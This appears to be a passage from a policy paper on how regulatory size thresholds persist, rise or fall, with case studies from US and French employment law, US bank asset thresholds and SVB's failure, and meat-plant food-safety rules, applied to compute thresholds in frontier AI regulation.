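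Congress widened the law's coverage in 1972, within seven years of the EEOC's opening. Despite that timing, the change does not fit well with the idea that coverage widens once officials have practice with a rule. Until then, the EEOC could investigate complaints and try to settle them, but it could not sue an employer that refused. The agency's own history describes it in those years as a "toothless tiger". The expansion came while the law was working poorly, as part of a package to repair it, and the committee report referred to correcting "the defects in its own legislation". The same vote widened coverage and made the law stricter, and civil rights supporters pressed for both.

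The wider coverage cost little to enforce because the agency could wait for workers to complain instead of keeping a register of every firm with 15 workers. Employment and pay practices later changed considerably in industries where many people worked for the newly covered firms, so the extension had practical effects. A complaint system would do less for rules on catastrophic AI risk, because a violation may have no victim to complain until the catastrophe happens.

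The threshold has stayed at 15 for more than half a century. Congress reused it in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, after an initial two-year threshold of 25 to give employers time to adjust. A second law at 15 makes a different number harder to justify because employers, lawyers and courts already know the existing one, a reason Pierson took from the economics of technology.

### Family leave

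The Family and Medical Leave Act gives workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for a birth, an adoption or a serious illness, and their job back afterwards. It covers private employers with at least 50 employees, and workers qualify only if their employer has at least 50 employees within 75 miles. Women's groups and unions campaigned for the law for eight years against the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it in 1990 and again in 1992. An earlier version of the bill would have lowered the threshold from 50 employees to 35 after three years, but its sponsors dropped the reduction to win votes. President Clinton signed the law in February 1993.

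Small employers had a better argument against required leave than against unemployment insurance. One worker's absence takes away a fifth of the staff in a five-person shop, compared with 2% in a firm of 50, and the shop's owner has to find a temporary replacement and then let that person go. Officials' lack of skill is a poor explanation for this threshold, because the Labor Department division that enforces it has also enforced the minimum wage since 1938, often at firms with far fewer than 50 workers.

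Supporters have repeatedly tried to lower the Family and Medical Leave Act's 50-employee threshold. Clinton asked Congress in 1999 to extend the law to workers at smaller companies. Representative Carolyn Maloney sponsored bills to reduce the threshold to 25, including one in 2009, and a more recent proposal, the Job Protection Act, would have reduced it to a single employee. None became law. Congress did amend the act to add leave for the families of service members in 2008 and to ease the hours test for airline crews in 2009. The 2008 change gave workers at covered firms more rights without extending the law to firms with fewer than 50 employees, as predicted by the theory that exempt firms organise to keep their exemption.

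Some states cover smaller employers than federal law does. Oregon's threshold is 25 employees. California cut its general threshold from 50 to five in 2021, and Connecticut cut its from 75 to one in 2022. These changes resemble the state experiments that preceded the 1954 extension of unemployment insurance, but no federal change has followed so far.

California also offers something close to a controlled comparison. Since 2004 it has paid family-leave benefits from a fund financed by workers' payroll deductions, and the programme has never had a 50-employee threshold. Until 2021, though, a new father in a ten-person firm could collect the benefit but had no general right to return to his job. The state gave workers in small firms the payroll-funded benefit from the start, but took another 17 years to extend job protection, which employers pay for, to firms that small.

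That is the better answer to the question about payroll administration. It removes the case for an exemption when the duty is a payment that officials can collect and pool. It weakens that case much less when the duty disrupts the firm itself, and the duties in frontier AI laws, such as writing a safety plan or undergoing an audit, do this.

### France's 50-employee threshold

A threshold can also discourage firms from growing. French law has long imposed extra duties at 50 employees. A firm that reached that size had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its employment contracts to the administration each month. Collective dismissals also became more expensive. An owner with 49 employees therefore had a reason not to hire another. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms just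 below a threshold "bunching". Banks also bunch below asset thresholds.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of the cost. It uses tax records on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and concentrates on roughly 200,000 manufacturers. Far fewer firms had exactly 50 employees than had 49. Firms just under 50 were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them could have managed a larger workforce and chose not to.

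Their model treats the rules as a tax on labour that starts at the fiftieth worker. Able managers run larger firms, and each decides whether growing past 49 is worth the extra cost. Without any threshold, the number of firms falls with size along a power law, so that it makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The tax makes firms above the threshold smaller than they would have been, which pushes the upper part of the line down without changing its slope. The size of the drop reveals the tax. If the tax multiplies labour costs by τ, the line falls by the factor

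T = τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ)),

where β is the slope of the power law and θ measures how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows. With θ set at 0.8 from earlier research, Garicano and colleagues estimated β at about 1.8 and τ at 1.023. The exponent is then −4 and T is about 0.91, so there are roughly 9% fewer firms at each size well above the threshold than the unbroken line would give.

A 2.3% tax on labour is not small for a firm that must pay it on every worker, but the estimate depends on θ. It falls to 1.7% if θ is 0.85 and 0.7% if θ is 0.9, and rises to 5.9% if θ is 0.5. The estimated fixed cost is, surprisingly, negative, at about 94% of one worker's wage. Reaching 50 workers therefore costs a firm 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, and the cost rises with each additional worker.

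The loss to the economy depends mainly on an assumption about wages. In the model, the rules reduce large firms' demand for workers, and wages then fall until everyone has a job again, which gives a total cost of 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of this is the expense of complying, which is a loss only if nobody values works councils and safety committees. The economists found no drop in wages just above the threshold, which would have been a sign that workers accept less pay in return for the protections. They grant, however, that fewer accidents might save public money.

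French wages do not fall so freely, because of a high minimum wage and strong unions. In their main estimate, Garicano and colleagues assume that wages fall only 70% as far as they would in a flexible market. The cost then rises to 3.4% of GDP, including about 140,000 lost jobs. They chose 70% to match the gap in long-run unemployment between France and the United States, which attributes that gap to one set of rules even though the two countries differ in many other ways. Two other methods gave fairly similar figures, 67% and 62%. In an earlier draft, they put the loss below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones, so the published figures are best read as the middle of a wide range.

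### Whether the firms at 49 are really there

Later work casts doubt on whether the cluster at 49 employees reflects firms' true sizes. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, concluded that a significant share of companies deliberately under-reported their workforce to get around the rules. They urge caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance, since a firm that employs 53 workers but reports 49 has not limited its growth to avoid the rules.

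*Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for the French government's policy institute, compared firm sizes in two official sources. In tax returns for 2018, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50. The payroll declarations that determine social contributions, which officials check, showed no marked cluster at 49. The headcount on a tax return is optional and missing from a third of returns, and the tax authority neither verifies nor uses it. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could matter much, because employers who lie to the authorities face fines and prison, but these penalties deter little when the figure is not checked.

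A smaller effect remained in the payroll data. Between 2015 and 2022, France had on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a smooth distribution would predict. If all of them had grown past 50, France would have had 15% more firms above the threshold in 2018. Firms in that range also grew slightly less. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that firms avoided the threshold by creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines, or using apprentices or interns, who do not count towards it. They caution that something other than the law may have caused the excess of firms below the threshold.

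The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Garicano and colleagues also tested their model on payroll data and got similar costs, because their estimate depends more on the shortfall of firms above 50 employees than on the spike at 49. Mikayelyan and colleagues fitted a single straight line through firms of 12 to 29 and 71 to 150 employees, which would make a modest drop after 50 appear as a slightly steeper slope. The rules probably do restrain some firms, but the spike seems to come largely from how firms report their headcount.

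Developers could avoid a compute threshold by keeping training runs below it or by underreporting the compute they use. A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, with far more control than an employer has over a growing staff, and regulators rely on the developer's own count.

### The PACTE law

France eased its thresholds in the PACTE law of May 2019, which took effect in January 2020. The government first asked six pairs, each a member of parliament and a company head, to draft proposals, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Most duties now start at 11, 50 or 250 employees. Duties that used to start at 20, such as a contribution to the national housing fund, moved up to 50. A firm now generally counts as crossing a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it, and one full year below it restarts the count. The older method of counting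 still applies to works councils and union delegates.

The threshold stayed at 50, but the law covers fewer firms. A company could employ 60 people for four years, drop to 49 in the fifth and restart the count with no new duties. *Amendement n° 520* (El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher) warned of this kind of avoidance and proposed cutting the five-year period to three, but it was never moved. *Amendement n° 702* (Potier, Battistel and colleagues) proposed the same cut and was defeated. In the other direction, *Amendement n° 507* (Viala, Cordier and colleagues, 2019) proposed raising the profit-sharing threshold to 100 employees and was also defeated.

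So far the easing has not had the effect its supporters wanted. Mikayelyan and colleagues found the same modest surplus of firms below 50 employees after the law as before it. Firms of all sizes grew faster in 2021 and 2022, probably because the job market was strong. The spike in the tax returns shrank, but it had started shrinking before the law. For every 100 firms reporting 48 or 49 employees, 39 reported 50 or 51 in 2016, and 52 did in 2022.

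Bunching also affects the politics of a threshold, because bunched firms will resist lowering it and support raising it. A firm that has held itself at 49 employees has given up growth for an exemption that it would lose if the threshold fell to 40. It would gain from a threshold of 100 because it could then grow, though firms would begin to bunch at 99. Such a firm is also larger and better managed than the typical exempt firm, so it is more able to lobby.

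Firms that bunch just below the threshold are a minority of those with a stake in it. In the model of Garicano and colleagues, every firm below the threshold gains from the rules on its larger rivals, because wages fall and small firms bear none of the cost. When wages are flexible, small firms' profits are about 7% higher than they would be without the rules. These firms therefore have a reason to defend the threshold and to keep duties strict for firms above it, even if they never expect to come near it themselves.

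Firms that stay just below 50 employees also provide an argument for raising the threshold. The secretary-general of the CPME, a French confederation of small businesses, has linked the threshold to the large number of its members with 40 to 50 employees. After PACTE, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale asked the government whether it would raise the threshold from 50 to 100, arguing that small companies often cap their workforce at 49.

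## Asset thresholds in US bank regulation

American banks, like the French deputy, have complained that a size threshold stops good firms from growing, and they have had much more success. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold in bank regulation from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for the change, collapsed in 2023 with assets of about $209 billion. By December 2026 regulators were preparing to raise several thresholds again.

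### The $10 billion and $50 billion lines

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company (a bank's parent company) with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They also had to keep enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a rush of withdrawals, and write a "living will" explaining how regulators could wind them up. The Fed ran an annual stress test that estimated each company's losses in a hypothetical recession. It could make the standards milder for the smaller companies above the threshold, but it had little power to exempt a company altogether.

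Other duties began at $10 billion. Banks above that line had to run their own stress tests, and the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined them for compliance with consumer law. Smaller banks had to obey the same law but kept their old examiners. The most expensive consequence came from Senator Richard Durbin's amendment, which capped the fee that a bank collects from the shop when a customer pays by debit card.

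The Fed's rule, in force from October 2011, allowed a fee of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and one more cent for banks with fraud controls. On a $40 purchase that comes to 24 cents, compared with an average of about 44 cents before the cap. Suppose a bank's customers make 80 million debit payments a year. When the bank crosses $10 billion in assets, it loses about 20 cents on each payment, or $16 million a year. If it earns 1% on its assets, its profit before the loss was $100 million, and it needs another $1.6 billion in assets to recover that profit. Its best size is therefore either just under $10 billion or well above $11.6 billion.

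In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) compared banks near the $10 billion and $50 billion asset thresholds with other banks, before and after the act, and found that banks just below a threshold grew more slowly once the act had passed. In *Regulatory Asset Thresholds and Acquisition Activity in the Banking Industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022) found that banks approaching $10 billion became more likely to buy other banks, which let them cross the threshold by a wide margin. The evidence is stronger at $10 billion because only a handful of banks are near $50 billion at any time.

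New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under the $50 billion threshold for years, and in 2016 it abandoned a merger that would have taken it over. After Congress raised the threshold, the bank bought a Michigan lender and then much of the failed Signature Bank, and its assets passed $100 billion in 2023. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by about 70%, partly to build up capital for the stricter rules at that size, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day.

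### The campaign to raise the $50 billion line

Some of the people responsible for the $50 billion line came to think it was too low. In May 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on regulation, suggested that $100 billion might be better. Barney Frank, the congressman whose name is on the act, later proposed about $125 billion. Frank had joined the board of Signature Bank by then, but he argued, much as Tarullo had, that a bank with $60 billion in ordinary loans does not threaten the financial system and that the stricter standards cost it far more, relative to its size, than they cost JPMorgan.

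Regional banks lobbied for a higher threshold. In March 2015 Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked for one in a statement to the Senate Banking Committee. The bank had about $40 billion in assets and was growing fast. Becker argued that its business carried little risk and that the rules would leave it less money to lend to start-ups.

In May 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which had cleared the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with 17 votes from the Democratic side. The act immediately ended the stricter standards for companies with less than $100 billion in assets. Companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion would be released 18 months later, unless the Fed chose to apply particular standards to them to protect financial stability or the safety of the bank. Opponents counted 25 of the 38 largest banks that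 would no longer face the standards automatically.

The bill also reduced paperwork on mortgages and trading for small local banks, which have customers in every state. Senators who would not have voted to help regional banks alone could therefore support it. Economic growth explains only a small part of the increase in the threshold, although supporters said that the economy had outgrown the old one. US output rose from about $15 trillion in 2010 to just under $21 trillion in 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. The rest of the increase to $250 billion reflected a judgement that banks of that size do not endanger the financial system.

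Banks that the rule covered or soon would cover campaigned to raise the threshold above their own size, and they succeeded. In employment law, by contrast, the employers defending the threshold were already exempt. Theories of entrenchment that look only at exempt firms would miss these banks. Coverage also narrowed after the Fed had spent eight years applying the standards, which counts against the prediction that coverage widens as an agency gains experience.

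Congress did not change the $10 billion threshold for the cap on debit card fees. Retailers save money on every capped payment and had already fought for the cap. In June 2011, a Senate amendment to delay it won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Stress tests bring nobody a comparable financial gain, and they had support from academics and consumer groups but not from any industry.

Bankers still oppose the Fed's debit-fee rule, and ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the American Bankers Association had asked the Fed to rescind it. Zywicki (2026), in *Bank asset thresholds are warping America's financial system*, called on Congress to reform the fee cap and other rules with "cliffs" at asset thresholds.

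### The 2019 tailoring rules

The 2018 act also required the Fed to vary its standards with a company's size and risk, where earlier law had only allowed it to. The Fed did this in October 2019 by sorting large banks into tiers, a process regulators call tailoring. Its board voted 4 to 1, with Lael Brainard against. Apart from the eight American banks whose failure could shake the world economy, which have a regime of their own, the tiers depend mostly on assets:

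| Assets | Main requirements under the 2019 rules |
|---|---|
| $700 billion or more | Full liquidity rules, daily liquidity reports, yearly Fed stress test |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Somewhat lighter liquidity rules for most, yearly Fed stress test |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | No standard liquidity ratio for most, Fed stress test every two years |

Other risks, such as heavy reliance on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, can also put a bank in a higher tier. Banks below $700 billion could exclude paper gains and losses on their bonds from their regulatory capital, an option that later proved important.

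### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, as technology start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. Because the Fed placed banks in tiers by their average assets over four quarters, the bank reached the $100 billion tier only in June 2021. Banks entering the tier also had time to prepare, so its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024, a year after it failed. If AI rules took effect on a similar timetable, a developer that multiplies its training compute several-fold each year could grow even more before they fully applied.

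Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, whose market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and tried to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for over $100 billion more (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). Regulators closed it on 10 March. Deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per customer, and 94% of its deposits were above that limit. Two days later regulators closed Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets, and the government guaranteed every deposit at both banks.

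### What the Fed blamed

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure within seven weeks. According to Fortune (2023), he blamed poor management, weaker regulation and lax oversight by Fed staff. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Barr also wrote that the failure had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework".

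Barr made two arguments against the 2019 rules. The first was that they had loosened the requirements on the bank. His staff calculated that under the earlier rules, it would have fallen about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would also have faced a Fed stress test sooner. The second was that examiners had come under pressure to be less assertive and to gather more evidence before acting.

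Defenders of the 2018 act replied that the old rules would not have saved the bank, and they have a good argument on that narrow question. Customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw some $140 billion of its roughly $170 billion in deposits, and no liquidity rule prepares a bank for losing four-fifths of its deposits in two days. The Fed's main stress-test scenarios in those years assumed low interest rates, which would have made a bank full of long-term bonds look healthier than it was. The stricter capital rule would have made the bank count losses only on bonds it had classified as available for sale, about $2.5 billion at the end of 2022. It would have ignored another $15 billion of paper losses on bonds the bank had promised to hold until they matured.

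But a rule can help well before a run starts. A bank that reports a 9% shortfall in December has to fix it, or explain to its supervisor why it has not, while it still has months to sell bonds or raise capital. No one can know whether its managers would have done so, though they had already ignored warnings.

### A second review

Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 rules, objected to Barr's review from the start. At her confirmation hearing to succeed him, she promised senators an independent review, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The Fed hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed commissioned the new review because the first, which its own staff had carried out, was done in a short time and had a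 limited scope.

Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported Starling's conclusion that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to risk being wrong, and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the 2018 tailoring mandate had not caused the delays. Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision when the Fed wrote the 2019 rules, had left the post in October 2021, before the worst of the trouble.

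The second instalment, published on 30 November, changed the emphasis. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), Starling now found that staff had taken substantial action without fixing the problem, and attributed the failure to divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks. 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) reports that Starling plans four instalments, with the last due in early 2027.

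Critics questioned both the review and the reviewer. In a February letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators told Bowman that several government reviews had already found the deregulation to be a key contributor to the failures. In a June letter, also on the website, they pointed to Quarles's connection to Starling and demanded that Bowman end the project. The Fed did not release the full September report. Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the report mainly assessed three earlier government reviews.

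Even if Starling is right, its finding addresses only the half of Barr's case about why examiners were slow. Lighter liquidity and capital requirements may still have contributed to the failure. Quarles's departure in 2021 doesn't rule this out, because the 2019 rules stayed in force after he left. The new review also lists paper losses larger than the bank's capital as a cause of the failure, and the 2019 rules let banks of this size leave some of those losses out of their capital figures.

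### Why the failure did not restore coverage

After the collapse, the politics seemed to favour a lower threshold. The failed bank had lobbied for the higher one, the Fed blamed the tailoring rules in its own review, and it could extend many standards to banks above $100 billion without a new law. In the week of the collapse, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter introduced a bill to repeal the relevant part of the 2018 act, but it did not pass the divided Congress. In July 2023 the agencies instead proposed new capital rules for all banks above $100 billion. The rules would have made these banks deduct paper losses on bonds available for sale from their capital. In August the agencies proposed requiring the same banks to issue long-term debt that could absorb losses in a failure.

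Banks mounted one of the largest lobbying campaigns against a financial rule in years, including television advertisements during football games. The 2023 plan would have raised required capital by an estimated 16% across the affected companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by about 19% for the largest banks. Barr, who had written the 2023 review, began the retreat in September 2024 with a revised version that roughly halved the increase for the largest banks. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, the tier Silicon Valley Bank had belonged to, he withdrew nearly everything except the treatment of paper losses. Regulators never finalised the plan, which "died with Trump's election", according to Kitco's *US banks expect victory in capital requirements as Trump regulators revamp rules* (2025).

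A smaller rule did get through in June 2024, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, required fuller wind-down plans from insured banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The replacement plan that regulators published in March 2026 also keeps the treatment of paper losses, though Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) describes the plan as a relaxation overall. Under it, large banks would have to count such losses over a five-year phase-in, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework*. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the capital rules soon. By then, three years and nine months after the collapse, none of the capital changes it prompted had taken effect.

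Section 2 predicts that a visible failure just below a threshold creates an opportunity to extend the rules, and this case only partly supports that prediction. Regulators did propose large changes after the failure, but the proposals needed a comment period, revisions and votes by several agencies, and 20 months after the failure an election replaced the people in charge. The guarantee of all deposits probably also shortened the opportunity, because customers got their money back and few voters had visible losses. By contrast, the 2008 crisis, in which millions of people lost their jobs and homes, led to Dodd-Frank in under two years.

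The Fed's delegated authority turned out to be weaker than it looked in 2018. Supporters of the act could point out that the Fed could still cover any bank above $100 billion if needed. But using that power meant starting a contested rulemaking after the need had become obvious, and the officials who inherited the power had different views about the need. A company facing an AI threshold that an agency may lower could likewise wait for the next administration.

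### The plan to raise the lines again

Bowman proposed in January 2026 that the Fed raise its thresholds in line with nominal GDP, which is national output not adjusted for inflation. In June testimony, Bowman (2026) argued that small, low-risk banks that merely grow with the economy cross fixed thresholds and become subject to requirements meant for much larger banks. The testimony gives the example of limits on lending to a bank's own directors, which have not changed for decades and now discourage local business owners from joining the board.

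The size of the increase in the thresholds depends on the starting date. *Risk.net*'s analysis, *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, puts the increase since the Fed's last update at 41.8%, which would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion. In September 2026, 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作*, relaying a Reuters report, gave similar figures from people familiar with the plan, with the top threshold rising to close to $1 trillion and some of the requirements that begin at $100 billion moving to close to $150 billion.

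U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist, the banks closest to $700 billion, would gain room to grow. Western Alliance and Zions could pass $100 billion without taking on all the duties that now begin there, and Pinnacle, already above that level, might lose some of them. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names American Express and Deutsche Bank's American arm among the biggest beneficiaries. Risk.net's list also includes Flagstar, formerly New York Community Bancorp, which would fall below the large-bank threshold.

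Bankers say that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost a bank tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. They also blame the thresholds for a shortage of mergers. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in the past decade, according to S&P Global figures that 证券时报 cites. That number alone is weak evidence that the thresholds deter mergers, because merger reviews and interest rates also discourage deals. If higher thresholds do lead to more mergers, some of the merged banks will be bigger than any the old thresholds held back, which critics of consolidation consider a risk in itself.

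The choice of 2019 as the base year matters more than the choice of index. US output roughly doubled between 2010 and 2025, so if Congress had indexed Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold to output from the start, it would now be about $100 billion, where the Fed's lower tier already begins. Indexing from 2019 assumes that year's thresholds were correct and raises them from there. A $150 billion threshold would still cover a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank at its failure, but not one the size of Signature.

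Only Congress can change the stress tests for banks in the $100 billion tier or the enhanced standards above $250 billion. In January, the two House Republicans who lead on the subject put forward a package to index asset thresholds to nominal GDP, Banking Dive reported. Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported a similar effort in the Senate in September. The Fed's own proposal, which Bowman said in early December was still in development, would adjust dollar limits every five years, but only in rules that the Fed issues by itself.

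Automatic adjustment would stop coverage from widening a little each year, as it does now, and anyone who wanted wider coverage would have to win a vote. Banks also have reason to welcome the five-year schedule because one-off threshold increases depend on sympathetic officials, and banks may not always have them.

Congress has been quicker to raise a threshold that affects small banks. Healthy banks below it get a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12. Congress raised the threshold from $500 million to $1 billion in 2015. The 2018 act raised it to $3 billion, and a housing act raised it to $6 billion in September 2026. It has grown twelvefold in eleven years, while the economy has less than doubled, so indexing would have produced a lower threshold than the one banks obtained by asking Congress.

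Meanwhile, the Fed's capacity to supervise has shrunk. Once reports that Bowman has cut the supervision division by about 30%. 杨, in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*, describes a plan to merge the supervisory work of the 12 regional Fed banks into five regions, each with one person in charge. The plan responds to Starling's complaint about unclear authority, and a clearer chain of command might well have helped in 2022. But if a later Fed wanted to lower the asset thresholds, a smaller staff would find it harder to take on more banks.

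### The $10,000 currency report

Inflation has expanded the reach of one American banking rule because its dollar threshold stayed the same. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury decide which cash transactions banks must report. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and left it there for more than half a century. By 2023 it took about $73,000 to buy what $10,000 had bought in 1972, so the rule covered deposits worth less than $1,400 in 1972 dollars. Banks and other businesses now file around 20 million of these reports a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in December 2024 that banks would have filed at least 90% fewer in each of the previous ten years if the threshold had risen with inflation.

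Banks have asked for a higher reporting threshold for decades without getting one, although the Treasury could have raised it without Congress. Police and tax investigators search the reports for evidence and object to losing them, so this rule has defenders inside the government, which the stress tests lacked. Banks also face no sudden jump in expense at a particular size, because software fills in most of the forms and each additional report costs little. A bank cannot avoid the duty by staying small, since it applies to all banks.

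Some bank customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones to stay under the reporting threshold. Congress made this a federal crime in 1986. A bank, however, can legally hold its assets at $9.9 billion to avoid the cap on debit card fees.

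## Phase-ins by company size that were completed or cancelled

Title VII's phase-in followed its timetable in the 1960s, and the law came to cover smaller employers without another vote. Three later rules were also scheduled to expand, either to much smaller firms or to many more firms. American meat inspectors kept to their published dates. American securities regulators postponed theirs six times before Congress cancelled the plan. The European Union abandoned most of its expansion before the second group of companies had filed a report.

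### Meat and poultry plants

In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected more than 700 Americans with a dangerous strain of E. coli, and four children died. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service had inspectors in every slaughterhouse, but they checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect E. coli. In 1996 the agency ordered every plant it inspected to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a plant lists the ways its products could make people ill and picks the steps where it can prevent that, such as cooking or chilling. It sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature, and records whether it met the limit. Slaughterhouses and plants that grind raw meat also had to keep salmonella below a set rate.

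The Food Safety and Inspection Service phased in its Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) requirements for meat and poultry by plant size. Plants with 500 or more employees had to start in January 1998, and plants with 10 to 499 in January 1999. Very small plants, those with fewer than ten employees or less than $2.5 million in yearly sales, had until January 2000. The agency had first proposed setting dates mainly by type of product, but plants objected that different dates for different products would confuse their staff. Phasing in by size also covered most of the meat sooner. According to *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), large slaughterhouses handled 75% of production, while very small plants made less than 2% of the country's meat and poultry, though they numbered about 3,400 out of 6,000 plants.

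Some plants asked for as long as 15 years, and others wanted the system to stay voluntary. The agency answered that the system had always been voluntary and most plants had not adopted it. But it gave the smallest plants 42 months, six more than it had proposed, and used the time to make compliance cheaper. It wrote 13 model plans and promised demonstration projects, including some on how the system could work in a plant with one employee. It dropped a daily testing requirement, so plants with very low output had to take samples for only a limited time each year. The agency's estimate of the yearly cost to the industry fell from $244.5 million to between $76 million and $89 million, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Key Facts* (1996). As the last deadline approached, the Department of Agriculture paid five universities to train very small plants, Food Engineering's *Last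 Call for HACCP Help* reported.

The agency already knew of all 3,400 small plants and sent inspectors to them, because a plant could not sell meat across state lines without the federal mark of inspection. Every plant, whatever its size, also had to write sanitation procedures by January 1997, so the smallest ones had three years of practice with written plans before they had to adopt the full system.

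The most serious attempt to stop the rule came in 1995, before the agency had finished writing it, when a House committee approved an amendment by Representative James Walsh that would have blocked the plan. Three meat trade groups that had earlier supported all or parts of the plan endorsed the amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Slows Inspection Reform*. Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman promised more hearings, and Walsh withdrew the amendment on the eve of the House vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meat Deal* (1995). On 30 December 1999, less than four weeks before the last deadline, seven trade associations petitioned for a narrower definition of a hazard and fewer grounds for calling a plant's system inadequate. One of the seven, the American Association of Meat Processors, has mostly small members. The associations supported HACCP itself, and none of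 the requests listed in the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Announcement of and Request for Comment Regarding Industry Petition* (2000) concerned the timetable.

The agency kept the January 2000 date partly by being lenient about what plants had to have ready. If a very small plant lacked an adequate plan but had made an effort, the agency suspended inspection, which would normally close the plant, but then put the suspension on hold. Most of these plants got 180 days, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Quarterly Regulatory and Enforcement Report* (2000).

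Oversight was weak for years afterwards. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) reported that inspectors recorded no HACCP violations in 55% of plants in 2001, which surprised the agency's own officials. In the three districts GAO examined, suspensions that should have been on hold for no more than 90 days stayed on hold for ten months on average. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point Implementation at Very Small Plants* (2005) found faulty HACCP plans at 9 of the 15 very small plants its staff visited, and at one plant they saw live rodents twice in two days. An audit five years earlier had found faulty plans at 14 of 15. The agency objected that 15 plants could not represent thousands, and the auditors replied that the agency's own records on hundreds of plants showed the same faults.

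The rule also lost some of its force in court during the same years that its coverage became complete. In 2000 a federal judge held that the agency could not base enforcement on salmonella results, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

### What happened to the small plants and to the meat

Very small plants closed in larger numbers during the phase-in, though the raw figures exaggerate the change. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002) tracked federally inspected red-meat slaughter plants in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*. Of the very small plants operating in 1993, 12.5% had left the business by 1996. Of those operating in 1996, 19.9% had left by early 2000. The second period was about a year longer, so an unchanged yearly rate would have produced a figure of about 16%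 (1 − 0.875^(4/3) ≈ 0.16). New very small plants also opened faster than before, probably because the economy was strong.

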